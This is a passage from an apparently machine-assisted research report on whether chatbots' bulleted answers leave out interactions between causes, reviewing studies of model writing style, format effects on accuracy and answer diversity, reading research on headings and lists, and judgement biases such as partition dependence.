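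Evidence from scientific writing is also mixed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more conjunctions in human texts; models often simplified them or replaced them with more complex connectives. But models used more adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "if", "because" or "although", which writers need to state an interaction. Together, the features explained only about 5.6 per cent of the variation between human and model texts, so none is likely to reveal much on its own.

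*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) measured how evenly rhetorical devices were spread through each of a set of argumentative essays, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Model-written essays averaged 0.75, compared with 0.67 and 0.70 for two groups of human essays, and they varied less from one to the next. This suggests that models follow a template more than people do. The model essays also ended with a neat resolution more often, in 76 per cent of cases against 67 and 69 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

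The best comparison of models before and after training concerns grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 words or so of each of 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with the next 500 words of the original on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The models included two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

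The raw versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned ones and GPT-4o wrote denser prose with more nouns. GPT-4o used 2.1 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") as people did, and joined words or phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often. Similarly, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports 14 per cent more nouns and half as many pronouns in model-written essays.

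This noun-heavy style makes it easy to list things within a sentence. One of Reinhart and colleagues' examples, from the larger tuned Llama, lists "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution" as separate harms that certain schemes reduce, although deforestation is one of the main ways of destroying habitats. Using verbs would have required the writer to decide what destroys what. But a sentence full of nouns can still state a connection, as "the effect of treatment depends on the supply of homes" does. The researchers counted grammatical forms and did not check whether the claims were true.

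They also found that GPT-4o greatly overuses words such as "tapestry" and "intricate", which suggest complex relations. A chatbot could therefore call homelessness "an intricate tapestry of factors" without saying how any of those factors are related. A study that counted words about complexity would overrate that answer.

Reinhart and colleagues show that training after pretraining can change how a model builds sentences, which is a deeper change than adding bullets. Preference training may not be responsible for any of that change, because the tuned Llama models had also been through supervised fine-tuning and they could not separate the effects of the two.

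### What survives a change of layout

The tendency to divide a subject may be more than a matter of layout. Sun and colleagues, whose classifiers could identify models by their Markdown, also told four models to answer in plain text with no lists or bold type. The classifier's accuracy in naming the model fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

Another model, GPT-4o mini, also rewrote the original answers. Accuracy was 92.2 per cent after paraphrasing and 92.7 per cent after translation into Chinese, but both kinds of rewrite can keep the original list, so these results don't rule out layout as the cue. A one-paragraph summary is a stricter test. Accuracy on summaries fell to 57.5 per cent, which is still more than twice the rate expected from guessing, so the models must differ in content as well as form.

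The surviving differences may or may not include how each model divides a subject. When Sun and colleagues removed special characters and shuffled all the words in each answer, which destroys any argument, the classifier still reached 88.9 per cent, so word choice is enough for most of its accuracy. Word choice could differ simply because one model gives more background than another. The study also compares models only with each other, so it would not reveal a habit they all share, such as leaving out interactions.

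Other research suggests that models can change the form of a text without changing what it says. Nature Asia's *Writing tools make language more similar* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, in which language models made writing styles more alike but left the overall meaning intact. But overall meaning is a coarse standard. Two answers about homelessness can cover the same five causes and differ only in that one adds "but treatment helps little while homes are short". They would score as nearly identical on most measures but lead a city council to different policies.

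### Whether a required format changes the answer

Experiments on required formats address the connection between form and content more directly, because they change only the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had ten models answer competition maths problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, either freely or in one of four formats. The formats were JSON and XML, which are used mainly to exchange data between programs; LaTeX, a typesetting language; and Markdown.

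The table gives the average change in accuracy when the prompt asked for Markdown, in percentage points, calculated from Lee and colleagues' results for each model:

| Type of problem | Six open models | Three newer closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate science | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Competition maths | −3.0 | +1.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −3.9 | +6.5 |

Across all three types, Markdown lowered the open models' scores by 2.9 points on average, and JSON lowered them by 5.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing, and two of them improved a lot on the puzzles. An older closed model, GPT-5 nano, lost 14.7 points on the same puzzles. The losses are therefore avoidable, and current leading chatbots are probably more like the three newer models.

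The logic puzzles are the most relevant here because their parts depend on each other. A clue about who lives in one house limits who can live in the next, so nobody can solve them one clue at a time. Among the open models, Markdown did the most harm on these puzzles, but the differences are small and vary between models.

Lee and colleagues trace much of the loss in accuracy to a change in the amount of visible reasoning. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71 per cent of cases, and the median difference across all cases was 162 tokens. Where the length changed most, in either direction, more than 40 per cent of answers that had been right became wrong. Letting the model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the answer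 also helped on these problems.

Required formats made writing worse too. When five models had to write in LaTeX, their scores from a judging model fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the text itself must have got worse. Hidden reasoning didn't solve this problem, which is a reason for caution about explanations of social issues, since they resemble the writing tasks more than the maths.

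A format can also affect which answer a model chooses when no answer is wrong. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave each model 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree", four times per format. With the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", made up 41 per cent of replies in ordinary chat and 64 per cent in JSON. The number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

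Parikh measured how unlikely each answer was, given what the other models said. Over all prompts, the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits when models answered in JSON, roughly as if the probability of a typical answer had risen from 29 to 33 per cent. XML had a similar effect. Two other data formats, YAML and CSV, had no reliable effect overall, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers more varied. Parikh thinks JSON and XML make answers more alike mainly because developers train models to use these formats when operating other software.

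In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) studied the chat template, the hidden text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Across five models and nine tasks, plain instructions produced more varied answers than prompts with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When one model wrote 1,024 news items with the template, they were overwhelmingly about science, while plain instructions also produced items about sport, health and politics. Even marking who was speaking with ordinary words reduced the variety.

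### How far these results apply to bullets

These experiments show that a format can change what a model says and how well it reasons, but they don't estimate the effect of bullets. Yun and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the layout of the answer, and Parikh's answers were single words, which can't be divided. Lee and colleagues' Markdown format required only one heading for the reasoning and one for the answer, so the model could still treat the problem as a whole.

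Square brackets did not narrow answers in Parikh's study, though they should have if structure itself had that effect. The effect seems to depend on what the model has learned to associate with a format, so findings about one format may not apply to others. Models are trained on bulleted recipes, meeting notes and textbook summaries, where items are usually short and separate. A chatbot that starts a bullet might therefore continue in that style and leave out the connections between items. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it.

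Variety is also different from accuracy. Ten answers about homelessness could all omit the shortage of homes, or all explain it correctly, whether or not they vary. Lee and colleagues' results are more useful because their problems have right answers. But a model could get a logic puzzle wrong for many reasons besides treating the clues as separate, such as running out of space to reason.

The prompts in these studies also required the format, whereas chatbots usually write lists without being told to. A model that uses lists only for questions that suit them might lose nothing, but reward models may not adjust to the question enough to teach this.

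### When division helps

Dividing a problem can be the best way to find its connections. In *The Agentic Leash*, the model first extracts a list of concepts. It then pairs every concept with every other, decides whether one affects the other, and quotes the text in support. For the five causes of homelessness, that means ten pairs, or twenty checks if it considers each direction. Nobody can check the pairs before naming the parts, so a list is a natural first step towards a map of the connections, but an answer that stops at the list leaves the connections out.

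A visible structure can also expose gaps. A council that lists five causes in one column and its current programmes in the next might notice an empty cell beside "people leaving prison". The same gap is easy to miss in a paragraph, which can read smoothly without mentioning a programme for that cause. A list is also easier to criticise, since a reader can point out that item three belongs under item one.

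Lee and colleagues' experiment gives this view some support. The required format seems to have helped GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast work through the clues. The researchers examined 100 cases per model in which only the formatted answer was right, and most of the free answers had failed because of real errors in reasoning. One open model, the larger Olmo, gave up and guessed in 16 per cent of its free answers to the puzzles, and a format with a required space for reasoning prevented this. These benefits appeared only on the logic puzzles, but those are the problems whose parts interact most.

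The same device hurt another open model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Its free-form answers often opened with a Markdown table that it filled in before working through the clues, so early mistakes spread to the rest of the answer. It did better in JSON because that format made it reason first. A table written after the reasoning would not have had this problem.

This suggests that the order of work matters more than whether the answer contains a list. Many chatbots now reason before they answer, and if that reasoning covers the connections, a list in the final answer might just be a convenient summary. But preference training could still affect which connections the summary includes, even when the reasoning is good.

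### A test with known interactions

Real cities are a poor test because experts disagree about what causes homelessness there. A simulated town avoids the problem. Its designers would write the equations that link five factors to the number of homeless households, so they would know every interaction in advance. For factors *i* and *j*, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = f_{ij} - f_i - f_j + f_0$$

Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is the number of homeless households when neither factor changes, *f<sub>i</sub>* and *f<sub>j</sub>* are the numbers when only one does, and *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the number when both do. In the earlier town, the number starts at 5. The clinic alone leaves it at 5, the new homes alone reduce it to 3, and both together reduce it to 0. The interaction is 0 − 5 − 3 + 5 = −3, because treatment prevents three cases of homelessness only once there are enough homes.

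The experiment would need many such towns, some with strong interactions and some with almost none, all described in the same terms. Then a model couldn't succeed by always saying that everything is connected, or by repeating what it has read about real homelessness. The prompt would include the result for each of the 32 combinations of five factors, each present or absent, so every model would have all the facts it needed.

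Each model would first answer an open question, such as why homelessness differs between these conditions and what the council should do. It would answer three times under the same word limit, once with no set format, once as a list and once in connected prose. In a separate conversation, it would answer direct questions, such as what would happen if the council opened a clinic but built nothing. A model that gets the direct question right can account for the interaction, so leaving it out of the open answer is a problem with presentation. A model that gets both wrong has a problem with reasoning.

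Checkers who don't know which model wrote an answer would compare it with the ten pairs and record how many important interactions it missed and how many it invented. Suppose three pairs have important interactions, and an answer names two of these and one interaction that doesn't exist. It has missed one of three (33 per cent) and invented one of a possible seven (14 per cent). Both figures are necessary because a model could lower the first just by claiming more interactions. The checkers should also record outright denials, such as "these causes act independently", since they are worse than not mentioning an interaction.

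To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers would start with a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They would train one copy with a reward model that favours lists and another with a reward model that is neutral on lists but otherwise as similar as possible. Zhang and colleagues have shown how to build such reward models. Comparing the copies with the starting model would show the overall effect of preference training, and comparing them with each other would show how much of that effect comes from favouring lists.

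The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose the starting model misses a particular important interaction in 30 per cent of its answers and the trained model misses it in 40 per cent. With one interaction checked per answer, about 350 independent answers from each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly four times as many answers.

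Testing feedback loops would require a second set of towns that change over time. A method called Loops That Matter can identify which loops drive a simulated system's behaviour. *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) notes that the method can't rank loops while a system is in equilibrium, or assess behaviour that the simulation never shows. The model would therefore have to explain the towns while they are changing, for example while rents are rising.

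If the copy trained to favour lists missed more interactions than the neutral copy, even in prose, while both answered the direct questions equally well, then training it to favour lists would have changed what it includes in its explanations. If the gap appeared only in lists, asking for prose should close it. If both copies missed more interactions than the starting model, by the same amount, the more likely cause would be raters' other preferences, such as a preference for definite statements. If both missed fewer than the starting model, preference training would be making answers more faithful to the problem, regardless of how many bullets they contained.

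## What readers understand from lists and from prose

A misleading list does harm only if readers believe it. Someone who knows the housing market may fill in connections missing from a list of causes, and someone who skims may miss connections even when the list includes them. The format's effect also depends on what the reader needs from the answer.

Suppose a councillor reads a chatbot's list of five causes of homelessness. She may need to find one fact, such as whether the list mentions people leaving prison, or remember the causes at a meeting next week. She may also need to understand how the causes relate, to predict that a new clinic won't get anyone housed while the town has too few homes. A format could help her find and remember facts without helping her make such predictions, but studies often report all three outcomes as "comprehension" or "learning".

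### Finding a fact

Psychologists have tested headings, numbering and underlining since at least the 1950s. Lorch (1989) reviewed this work in *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes*. He defined such devices, which he called signals, as ways of emphasising a text's content or structure without adding to the content.

Headings make searching faster. In experiments by Hartley and Trueman that Lorch describes, readers found the answer to a specific question sooner when the text had headings, whether or not they had already read the text. In another experiment, breaking a short technical text into indented units had a similar effect. Speed is most of what matters to someone checking a dosage or an opening time.

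Lists also suit procedures such as recipes, because the numbers show the order of the steps. A numbered list of causes has the same layout, but its numbers usually carry no information, since swapping items two and four wouldn't change the answer.

### Remembering the points

Headings also help people remember a text, though only modestly, and the benefit depends on the type of test. The studies in Lorch's review that found no reliable effect of headings had all used recognition tests, in which people pick out what they read from a set of alternatives instead of recalling it freely or from a prompt. Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley (2012), in *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing*, report the same pattern. Their explanation is that headings draw attention to a text's topics, and readers later use their memory of those topics as a plan for retrieving the rest.

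Numbering seems to work in much the same way. Lorch and Chen found that people read numbered sentences more slowly than unnumbered ones and then remembered more in free recall, but no more in cued recall. The numbers therefore probably helped them retrieve the points rather than learn more about each one. Similarly, readers given an overview at the start of a text remembered something about more of the topics, but no more about each topic they remembered. The councillor might therefore remember all five causes at her meeting but know no more about any of them than if she had read the same sentences without numbers.

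A heading can also make a minor topic more prominent. Lorch and Lorch, in *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. Headings also made people more likely to include a topic in a summary, but only when the text had discussed it briefly. This is useful if the brief point matters, but if a chatbot gives a trivial cause its own heading, the reader may well repeat it alongside the main cause.

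Bold type and underlining have narrower effects. In the studies Lorch reviews, people remembered the marked words better, but usually remembered the unmarked ones no better and sometimes worse. In two experiments that marked four or five kinds of content with different combinations of colour, typeface and underlining, people tended to remember everything less well. Chatbots often put the name of a cause in bold and leave the explanation plain. If these older results apply to chatbot answers, the bold type may help readers remember "addiction" but make them less likely to remember the clause about when addiction leads people to lose their homes.

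### Grasping how the parts relate

The best evidence in Lorch's review that signals can improve understanding comes from the psychologist Richard Mayer and his colleagues. They identified the main concepts in scientific texts and the relations between them, then emphasised both with several kinds of signal at once. Readers of the marked versions were no better at recognising facts or exact wording, but they recalled more of the concepts and gave better solutions to problems based on the text.

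This counts against any general claim that visible structure hinders understanding. However, Mayer's signals marked relations that an expert had already worked out, whereas a chatbot's headings usually just name the parts. According to Lorch, as of 1989 nobody had tested whether headings or numbering improve comprehension on their own.

Headings can also mislead readers. Several researchers wrote texts with two competing themes and changed only the title, and readers remembered more of the content that fit the title they saw. Lemarié and colleagues also describe a study of work documents whose titles covered only part of the content, in which participants failed to identify the topics the titles left out.

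Lists rarely give an interaction between causes its own heading. The third item in the councillor's list might mention that treatment depends on the supply of homes, but she may miss this if she follows the bold labels. She would then come away thinking the five causes are separate, even though the answer was accurate.

Readers who already know a subject could fill in some of the connections that a list leaves out. In experiments by Dooling and his colleagues, a title about a familiar subject led people to "remember" content that the text had never contained. Similarly, a councillor with long experience of housing might read a bare list and later remember a connection that she had supplied herself. A newcomer is more likely to ask a chatbot but has much less knowledge to draw on.

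The content of a heading also matters. Lemarié and colleagues contrast "Pandas", which names a subject, with "Air Moves Faster across Top of Wing", which states a conclusion. A chatbot could likewise replace the label "Addiction" with "Treatment helps only once there are enough homes", which would put the interaction where readers look first. Research on headings has largely ignored this difference, and some studies give no examples of the headings they used, so we may learn little about either kind from an average effect of headings.

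Sentences that state a connection do seem to help. Glover and colleagues gave people a two-chapter text in which half the paragraphs of the second chapter contained a reminder of a related paragraph in the first. People spent longer on the paragraphs with reminders, remembered them better, and tended to recall them together with the related paragraphs. Lorch points out that nobody read a version without reminders, so the better memory for these paragraphs may have come at the expense of the others.

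Whether lists weaken memory for relations probably depends on what happens to connectives such as "because", "unless" and "when". The psychologist Bonnie Meyer counted many of these as signals. Lorch disagreed, because connectives state part of the content. A researcher can delete a heading and leave the text coherent, but usually has to rewrite a sentence after deleting its connective.

By this definition, adding numbers to a paragraph changes only its layout, but reducing "addiction leads people to lose their homes when landlords have many applicants" to two bullets, "Addiction" and "Housing shortage", removes information. Experiments on signals typically keep the sentences intact, and Lorch reports no loss of memory for how ideas relate when headings or numbering are added. These experiments can't show what readers lose when a writer drops connectives to shorten the items.

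### Bulleted slides

The best-known criticism of bullets is by Edward Tufte, a statistician and expert on information design. His *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003) argued that bulleted slides break reasoning into fragments and leave out how the fragments fit together. One of his examples was a slide that Boeing engineers prepared for NASA in January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The slide's heading presented earlier test results as reassuring about the damage. Readers had to reach the last few bullets to learn that the foam was far outside the range of the tests, at 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

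Tufte did not test his argument with an experiment, and he chose this slide after the disaster. A paragraph could also have put the crucial figures last. The heading may have misled readers more than the bullets did, since the research on titles suggests that readers would have looked for information that supported it.

Experiments on slides tend to compare whole designs. In *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension* (2013), Garner and Alley showed engineering students a narrated talk with one of two sets of slides. Students who saw full-sentence headings and pictures understood the talk better than those who saw short topic headings and bullets. This fits Tufte's criticism, but the sets differed in headings and pictures as well as bullets, so any of these could explain the result.

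### Learning from a summary

Chatbots change the layout of information, and they also find and combine sources for the reader. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people learn less deeply when a model does this work for them. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments' main tasks. In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research planting a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. In the second, 1,979 people did the same task but could enter only one query. They all received the same results, either as links to websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The third compared Google's ordinary search with its AI Overview,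 using the topic of how to lead a healthier life.

People who used summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter and more similar to each other, and recipients were less likely to adopt the advice. Even when the summaries included live web links, people who used them still felt they had learned less.

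These experiments did not hold layout constant. The second kept the facts the same, but one group worked through links while the other read a finished text. The difference between the groups could come from the effort of combining sources, in which case a prose summary would have had the same effect as a bulleted one.

The measures also provide little evidence of whether people understood how soil, water and sunlight affect each other. "Shallower" knowledge here means that people reported learning less and gave sparser advice. Short, similar texts can all be correct, for example if they all give the same sensible warning about frost. Participants also received the same payment whatever the quality of their advice, so some may have known more than they wrote.

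Studies that tested knowledge directly have had mixed results. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) cites one in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) found that the share of a reader's notes produced by AI had no measurable effect on comprehension. Their participants read documents of about 500 words and answered six multiple-choice questions on each one two hours later. Multiple-choice questions may not be sensitive enough to detect an effect, since recognition tests also tended not to show the effects of headings.

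*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which people learned from a video with an AI-generated text summary, an AI-generated mind map (a diagram of linked topics), or neither. Both aids improved scores on an immediate test. This suggests that a summary can help in more than one format, but the experiment did not compare lists with prose.

### The same understanding with less effort

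In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) did ask people how pieces of reasoning fit together. They built a system that merges several models' reasoning about a question into a single graph, where the nodes are reasoning steps and the links show which steps support which.

The researchers gave 18 graduate students questions about tax law, medicine and short stories, with explanations in three formats: the graph, reduced to the best-supported reasoning for each of two competing answers; twelve separate attempts by models, with a count of their votes; and a transcript of four models debating over three rounds. The students had to identify the main point behind the majority's answer, then the step where the disagreeing attempts diverged.

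| Format | Correct (%) | Median minutes per question | Median effort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 82 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Twelve attempts with votes | 82 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79 | 4.4 | 3 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The graph took significantly less effort than the twelve attempts. It also took less time, but that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Fourteen of the 18 students said they would prefer the graph in future.

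The sample is too small to show that the formats are equally good. Each student saw two explanations per format and answered two questions about each, for a total of 72 answers per format. The margin of error on the difference between two formats is therefore roughly ±13 percentage points, so any of the formats could have a substantial advantage that the study didn't detect. The formats also differed in content and length, because the graph left out the models' full reasoning.

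Still, people have good reason to prefer a structured format if it lets them understand an explanation equally well with less work.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are often poor judges of how well they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing a full explanation of how the device works. Rozenblit and Keil took this drop as evidence of an illusion of explanatory depth, which Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, define as overestimating one's understanding of a topic.

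The illusion matters for lists because explaining something requires knowing how its parts relate, as well as what they are called. Most people can name the slider and the teeth of a zip, but fewer can say how the slider makes the teeth lock. Similarly, the councillor might recite five causes of homelessness and not realise that she doesn't know how they combine until she tries to explain them.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* tested whether a chatbot makes the illusion worse. The study split 102 university students into three groups and asked them to explain the answers to four questions. One group first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and the third received none. All the students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations,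 and then rated them.

The gap between prediction and later rating was largest in the chatbot group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than students who received the same texts directly, so part of their larger gap may reflect a correct judgement that their explanations were poor. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a conference presentation, appears to report the same study, so the two should probably not count as separate evidence.

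Both groups received the same texts, so the difference must come from getting them through a chatbot rather than from their content. Perhaps the students read the texts less carefully when a chatbot supplied them. The result needs repeating because each group had only about 34 students. It also doesn't show whether lists make the illusion stronger. They plausibly could, because they help people recall the names of the parts, which is easy to confuse with understanding. Well-written prose might create the same false impression because it is easy to follow.

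The same design could separate these possibilities if everyone used the chatbot and only the fixed answers varied. One group would read about homelessness in connected prose, a second would read the same sentences as a numbered list, and a third would read a list of shorter items without the connectives. All three groups would then look up a fact, recall the causes, and predict what a clinic would achieve with and without new homes.

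Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent accuracy in readers' predictions would take nearly 400 readers per group. If only the third group made worse predictions, the missing connectives would be the cause, and chatbots could keep their lists if they wrote the connections into the items. If the second group also did worse, the layout itself would be the cause.

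## How certain readers become

A councillor who has missed the connections between five causes of homelessness does less harm if she knows her understanding is incomplete. She can ask a housing officer, or try the clinic in one district first. If she is sure of the list, she will probably do neither. Her confidence therefore matters as well as her understanding, and researchers measure the two separately.

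Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose the councillor makes 20 predictions based on a chatbot's answers. She is 90 per cent sure of ten and 60 per cent sure of the other ten, and six out of each ten come true. Her 60 per cent predictions are perfectly calibrated, but she was 30 points too confident about the rest. Expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

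$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big| = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.9 - 0.6| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.15$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of predictions at confidence level *m*, *N* is the total number of predictions, conf is the average confidence at that level, and acc is the share of predictions at that level that came true.

Low calibration error alone doesn't make confidence useful. If the councillor had been 60 per cent sure of all 20 predictions, her calibration error would be zero, but her confidence wouldn't show which twelve were right. Researchers call the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones discrimination. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

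People are often overconfident even without a chatbot. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been right 99 per cent of the time, but only 73 per cent were. Readers' high confidence in a chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the answer's format without a comparison group.

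### Causes the list leaves out

A list can affect what readers believe about causes it doesn't name. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied this with a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. One group of students saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw versions with three of the named branches missing. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so estimates for that branch should have risen by the full amount the first group had assigned to the missing branches.

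| Branch | Full tree | Starting, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *Correct figure for "all other problems"* | *7.8* | *46.8* | *61.1* |

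Estimates count as correct here if they are consistent with those of the students who saw the full tree. Without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, students should have assigned six times as many failures to "all other problems", but they assigned less than twice as many. Students who saw the full tree had attributed 39 in 100 failures to those three branches. Students who saw the shortened tree added only about 6 of those 39 to "all other problems" and attributed the rest to the causes they could still see.

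Professional mechanics made the same mistake. Those who saw this shortened tree put 21.5 failures in 100 under "all other problems", but the estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that the figure should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing failures to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16 per cent. But the two groups of mechanics had only 29 people in total, so the difference may not be reliable.

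In a further experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. An incomplete list can apparently make the whole problem seem smaller.

All the trees had the same layout, so the students' estimates differed because of which branches the tree named. The experiment concerns what this report calls completeness. The tree also had a labelled place for missing causes, which gave the students a clear chance to notice the omission. The councillor's list of five causes has no such item, so she may not think about missing causes at all.

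### Events and their descriptions

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

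$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Breaking a description into specific possibilities tends to increase its support. Suppose "addiction" has a support of 3 for someone wondering why a neighbour lost his home, and "some other cause" has a support of 1. She will judge addiction 75 per cent likely. If naming debt, eviction and divorce raises the support for the other causes to 3, her estimate for addiction falls to 50 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the neighbour.

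Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors, who read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus appendicitis and two further diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 per cent. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one.

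In another experiment, 52 doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164. Each group had given too much weight to the outcome it was asked about.

The theory predicts that this excess disappears when there are only two possibilities, because the formula makes their probabilities add up to one. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students to estimate the chances of surviving or dying in hospital, the averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to almost exactly the predicted total. But in experiments that Idson, Krantz and colleagues describe in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, some pairs added up to more than one and others to less.

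The descriptions also affected treatment. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and headache who had been taking steroids for years. Half the students read a final sentence stating that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the others, the same sentence also named four more serious conditions. Of the students who read only about sinusitis, 20 per cent wanted a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent of those who read the longer sentence.

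The longer version was ordinary prose, with no bullets or numbers, so what a text names can change a decision even without list formatting. The result also supports using long lists. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories to reduce overconfidence, because it stops one obvious diagnosis from crowding out the rest. A chatbot that names eight causes of homelessness may leave the councillor less sure of her favourite explanation than one that names two.

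### Spreading belief evenly

Forgotten possibilities may be only part of the explanation. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by giving every item on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect researchers call partition dependence.

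The effect is easiest to see in a reader who spreads her belief evenly across a list and doesn't adjust at all. If a chatbot lists four causes of homelessness and "other", she gives each of the five items 20 per cent. If the chatbot instead splits each named cause in two, for example "addiction" into "alcohol" and "drugs", the list has nine items and she gives "other" only 11 per cent. "Other" still covers the same causes, but she now thinks the list is more nearly complete.

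If the chatbot splits only addiction into two causes, addiction's share rises from one fifth to two sixths, or 33 per cent. Presenting one cause as two is an error about distinctness, but it also makes that cause seem more important.

If the four extra causes are instead new ones that used to belong under "other", that item should shrink, because it covers less. The mistake is then in the short list, where the reader gave the four unnamed causes and everything else in "other" only 20 per cent between them. With the long list, the reader gives the same causes five ninths, or 56 per cent. The students made this error about cars.

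Real readers fall somewhere between an even split and their own beliefs. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models their judgements as a mixture of the two. If an event covers *k* of the *n* items on a list, and *p* is the probability that the reader's own knowledge supports, a simple version is

$$\text{judged probability} = \lambda\,\frac{k}{n} + (1 - \lambda)\,p$$

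The weight λ is 1 for someone who splits evenly and 0 for someone whom the list doesn't affect.

Two experiments by Fox and Clemen make it possible to estimate λ. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe how business students judged whether a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. For some students this was one range out of four, and for others it was three ranges out of four. The question concerned either the Jakarta index, about which most knew nothing, or the American NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well. In the other experiment, members of a professional society for decision analysis judged whether its membership would pass 1,000 within five years. The last column is worked out from the formula:

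| Judgement | Median as few ranges (%) | Median as many ranges (%) | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index, 1 or 3 ranges of 4 | 25 | 75 | 1 |
| NASDAQ index, 1 or 3 ranges of 4 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Society's membership, 1 or 4 ranges of 5 | 12 | 27 | 0.25 |

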